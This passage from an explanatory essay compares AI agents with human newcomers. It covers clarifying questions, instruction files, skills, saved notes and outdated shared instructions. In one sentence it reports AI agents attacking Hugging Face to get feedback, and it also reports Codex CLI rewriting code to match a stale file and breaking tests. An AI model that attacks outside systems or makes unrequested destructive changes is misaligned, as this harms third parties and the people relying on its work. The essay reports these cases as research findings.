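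Across five models, separating the two ratings improved the F1 score for asking, which balances precision and recall, by about 0.28 over a method that used one confidence rating. But it may have distracted the agents a little, since they completed 27.0% of all tasks, compared with 28.6%.

The models also behaved very differently under the same instructions. GLM-4.7 asked questions in response to 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, while GPT-5.1 did so for 11%. This variation is the closest equivalent to personality differences among newcomers. Both models are now old, but a company that switches models may still find that its agent asks much more or much less than before.

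### Which information agents need

Many missing details hardly matter, although Wang and colleagues treat the missing information as essential. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the table. The table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

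The researchers trained a small model to ask valuable questions, using simulated users who had limited patience, though the model did not know how much. In 456 sessions, 76 people then used image-making assistants to try to match a reference picture. The training helped people get significantly closer to the picture with fewer questions and in less time. Choosing better questions can therefore reduce the burden on the user without leaving the agent less informed.

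The missing details in all these experiments are referent information, such as a delivery deadline, the color of a shirt or the contents of a picture. So are most of the gaps that researchers plant in tests of agents, partly because such gaps are easy to create and score, and partly because of what people use agents for. Someone who delegates an invoice, for example, mainly wants the agent to know how to pay it.

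Agents need appraisal information too, but they can often get it without asking a person. A coding agent can run tests on its work, and an accounting system may reject a faulty payment. Feedback that arrives after a task ends helps an agent with later tasks only if somebody saves it. Agents can also take extreme measures to get appraisal information, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

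Relational information matters little to most agents. An agent that pays a single invoice and keeps no notes has no lasting relationship with the manager to maintain. An agent that stays with a team, like Google's Team Agent, needs more relational information because its colleagues will remember the messages that annoyed them.

Even an agent with a single task can use some relational information, because whether it should ask depends on how its principal takes interruptions. Wang and colleagues assume that the system already knows how available the principal is and the cost of an interruption. When they made the system underestimate availability by 20 percentage points, costs rose to as much as 10.3% above the lowest possible. A newcomer learns such things from a supervisor's sighs or an open office door. An agent would have to learn them from how quickly and fully its principal has replied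 before, or ask outright.

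## What agents do that the tactics leave out

Miller and Jablin's seven tactics are all ways of finding something out, and their typology leaves out other situations that an agent with the $4,200 invoice may be in. Somebody may have put the approval rule in a file that the software loads before the agent starts, in which case the agent may not need to look for it. The agent may also have learned the rule last week and lost it, or another copy of the agent may already have asked the manager.

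### Instruction files and skills

An instruction file is a plain text document that people write for an agent. The software puts it in the agent's context window at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many other coding agents use AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a company can write one for all its staff, a team can write one for its project, and users can add their own preferences. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a user retypes a correction from the last session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. It also recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer ones less reliably.

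Skills get around this limit by loading in stages. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs the agent can run. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent starts with only each skill's name and description. If a description seems relevant, the agent opens the main instructions, which can point to further files. A finance department might have a skill for paying suppliers, with the approval rules in the main file and the rules for foreign currencies in another. Anthropic compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

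Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, argues that companies need to write down their knowledge specifically for agents. Models learn common programming practice from public text, but they can't learn one company's private conventions that way. An agent therefore guesses, breaks a convention, is corrected, and then repeats the process with the next convention. The failed attempts and corrections fill its context window, which makes its later work worse. Ordinary company documents don't solve this, because they are written for readers who can interpret them and ask colleagues questions. Bakal proposes short units that each cover one action, including which tools to use, what limits apply, what to do next and how to check the result automatically.

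Yahoo, where Bakal works, has 87 skills of this kind. The 67 engineers surveyed there estimated that they saved 2.6 hours a week on average, but their estimates don't show whether the agents made fewer mistakes.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested instruction files on 138 programming tasks from 12 real projects. Agents followed the files, but files written by the projects' developers improved the success rate by an average of only 2.4%, which could be due to chance. Across the whole study, instruction files raised costs by more than 20%. However, the files had little opportunity to help, because the researchers had rewritten the task descriptions to be precise. They had also designed the new tests to accept any working solution, so agents got no credit for following a team's conventions.

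Instruction files are closer to the handbooks and training that researchers call socialization tactics than to any tactic on Miller and Jablin's list. A skill is partly different because the agent chooses whether to open it, as it does with any other record. An agent that doesn't know that small invoices have a special rule may not open the file that contains it.

### What people will share with an AI

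Somebody has to supply the knowledge that goes into a skill. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether people are less willing to supply it for AI than for other people. Each of 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management worked on a realistic problem from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the participant could approve. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned their answers into a draft skill, which the participants could correct.

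Finally, participants decided whether to let their organization reuse the material. The researchers had told each participant, at random, that either AI systems or human professionals would use it. Of the 30 people in the AI group, 23 (76.7%) agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 (96.8%) in the human group. The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been if one more person in the human group had refused.

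The AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise and more control over how others interpreted it. Five of them mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. They also cared more about getting credit and being able to correct or withdraw what they had shared. Only eight of them mentioned the benefits to others, compared with sixteen in the human group.

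Song and colleagues described the AI only in general terms, so the results don't show whether people objected to its autonomy, its scale or something else. Participants were also free to refuse, which employees may not be.

Miller and Jablin were mainly concerned with what newcomers lose by asking, but when an agent asks, the person who answers also has something to lose. An employee who explains an approval rule to a new colleague helps one person, who may return the favor. If the employee puts the rule in a skill instead, it helps every agent that loads the skill, and the employee may become easier to replace. People could therefore be more reluctant to answer an agent than a newcomer, however tactfully the agent asks.

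### Whether saved notes stop repeated mistakes

Unlike a newcomer, an agent without saved notes does not become less uncertain over time in the job. Claude Code can read instruction files and also save notes for itself. It decides what is worth keeping, and the software loads the first part of its main notes file into each new session.

A note can solve the problem completely if all the agent lacks is a fact. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test on a project with two interchangeable login modules, where only a team decision determined which one to use. Agents in a new session chose the wrong module every time when they had no record of the decision, and never when they had one.

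Learning from a mistake is harder because the agent has to recognize the lesson. In *PRECEPT*, the main study of this, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) followed three coding agents through 14 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, an agent wrote a program that worked but had a security weakness. The researchers showed it the failed security test, and it fixed the weakness 85.7% of the time. They then gave it other tasks in which it could make the same type of mistake. In new sessions, agents made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never made the earlier fix.

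The agents' software had memory features, but none of the agents saved a note about the fix unless the researchers asked. These are the shares of runs with the same type of weakness when the later task came immediately after the fix:

| | Variant of the fixed task | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session, after the agent wrote a note on request | 13.9% | 13.9% |

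Notes helped as much as keeping the original conversation, but the improvement was clear only on variants of the same task. The smaller improvement on different tasks could be due to chance. Nearly half the notes described the lesson in terms of the original task's functions or data, like writing "invoice 4417 needed a second approval" when the lesson is that all small invoices need one.

Very general advice didn't help much either. Giving the agents all 218 items from a published list of secure programming principles made no measurable difference, but restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand reduced mistakes to 16.7%. Guo and colleagues then built a system that rewrites such principles in response to an agent's own failures and keeps a change only if new runs show it helps. Agents with these principles repeated their mistakes in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% for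 agents with their own notes. All three agents ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6, so agents on other models may learn better or worse.

Agents also have to consult what they have saved. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of related tasks in separate sessions, with and without access to what they had saved. Access raised all seven models' scores by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.23 to 0.37 when agents needed to remember a simple fact, but only 0.05 to 0.11 when the test was whether they would look for an answer already in storage. Agents often planned before checking their notes.

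These studies measure mistakes and task performance, not the questions agents ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes an agent that uses memory to avoid repeating questions, but only within one session. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents stop repeating questions across sessions.

### One answer for every copy

When an agent learns the approval rule and saves it in a shared file, every agent that loads the file has it, so the manager needs to answer only once. New employees each have to find out the rule, even after a colleague has learned it.

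Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often agents will use the answer. Suppose that guessing costs an average of $20 per invoice in corrections, and that a question takes $50 worth of the manager's time. If the answer is useful for only one invoice, guessing is cheaper. If agents will use it for 200 invoices, asking costs only 25 cents per invoice. An agent that considers only its own task will therefore ask too few questions.

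Agents don't automatically share what they learn. The notes Claude Code writes for itself stay on one machine, so two copies in the same department may work from different information. SAP, a business software company, has built a system that collects what its coding agents learn, with users' approval, and makes it available to other agents. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that by July 2026, 900 contributions from selected teams had produced 1,144 saved questions and answers, though nearly half the contributions produced none. SAP was still evaluating whether the answers were useful and up to date.

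When agents share notes, the newcomer could be the individual session, which is always on its first day, or the whole group of agents that use the notes, which may have worked there for two years and learned from thousands of sessions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) takes something like the second view, and argues that a shared record lets "a collection of stateless agent executions" work as a team. The choice affects what researchers would measure. A session that asks nothing might look like a shy newcomer, when another session asked its questions months ago.

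### When the saved answer is wrong

When agents share an answer, they also share any error in it. Suppose the manager gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. If 200 agents ask separately and the errors are independent, about ten will get the wrong rule, and the conflicting answers may alert somebody. If one agent asks on behalf of all 200, there is a 95% chance that they all handle their invoices correctly and a 5% chance that they all handle them incorrectly. The average number of errors is the same, but widespread error is much more likely, and there are no conflicting answers to reveal it.

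A correct answer can also go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and broke the project's tests in 17 of them.

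Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Models learn to give instructions priority over anything they read through a tool, which protects them from malicious text in web pages and files. They receive the instruction file as an instruction but read the code through a tool. When the researchers added a sentence that gave existing code priority, 91.4% of choices followed the code. But if a team had just adopted a new convention and hadn't updated its code, that sentence would lead the model to follow the old convention. If the instruction file requires one approval for small invoices and the log shows two, the agent should ask which is current.

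An outdated instruction can also persist without causing any visible failure. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real outdated instructions in 732 runs. One was a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs, then worked around the problem and nearly always fixed the bug they had been given. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls each time. The researchers detected no extra effort with the other two instructions.

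None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next session would run into the same problem. They may have been right to leave the file alone, since other people rely on it and nobody had asked for a change, but they could have reported the problem. For the most part, they told the user about the outdated instruction only when it interfered with checking their own fix.

Even an explicit correction may not replace the old answer. In some of the sessions Xue and colleagues examined, the agent noted a correction but read the older record in the next session. The person who gave the original answer is often best placed to notice that it is out of date, but may not know that agents are still using it. One of Song's participants asked to be notified when answers are reused for this reason.

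### Whether an agent is a newcomer at all

These differences suggest that "newcomer" is a poor model for an agent. A newcomer is one person who learns the job gradually and wants the respect of people they will keep working with. An agent may start with the handbook already loaded, lose what it learned when the session ends, and share its notes with many copies of itself. A manager who thinks of the agent as a newcomer may expect it to learn the job over time, and so leave out of its instruction file things that an employee would pick up within a month.

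Bakal calls the parallel with human onboarding "structural, not metaphorical", because new engineers also guess at conventions, break them and need correction. But engineers usually remember the correction, whereas Guo's agents, after being corrected, repeated their mistakes about as often as agents that had never been corrected.

Miller and Jablin's typology describes acts rather than people, so a researcher can classify each step in an agent's trajectory without deciding what counts as the newcomer. For example, "Does this one need a second approval?" is an overt question whether the speaker started that morning or ten years ago.

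This reply works for the list of tactics, but not for Miller and Jablin's predictions about when people use them. Those predictions depend on the person becoming less uncertain with experience and having an image to protect. The list also leaves out writing down an answer for the next session, which matters much more for agents than for people. If an agent doesn't save an answer, the manager may have to answer the same question again the next day.

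People also forget things, use handbooks and pass on outdated rules, so their contrast with agents can be exaggerated. An agent with a good shared file is like a temporary worker with a thorough handover folder, who has fewer questions to ask but needs to check that the folder is still correct.
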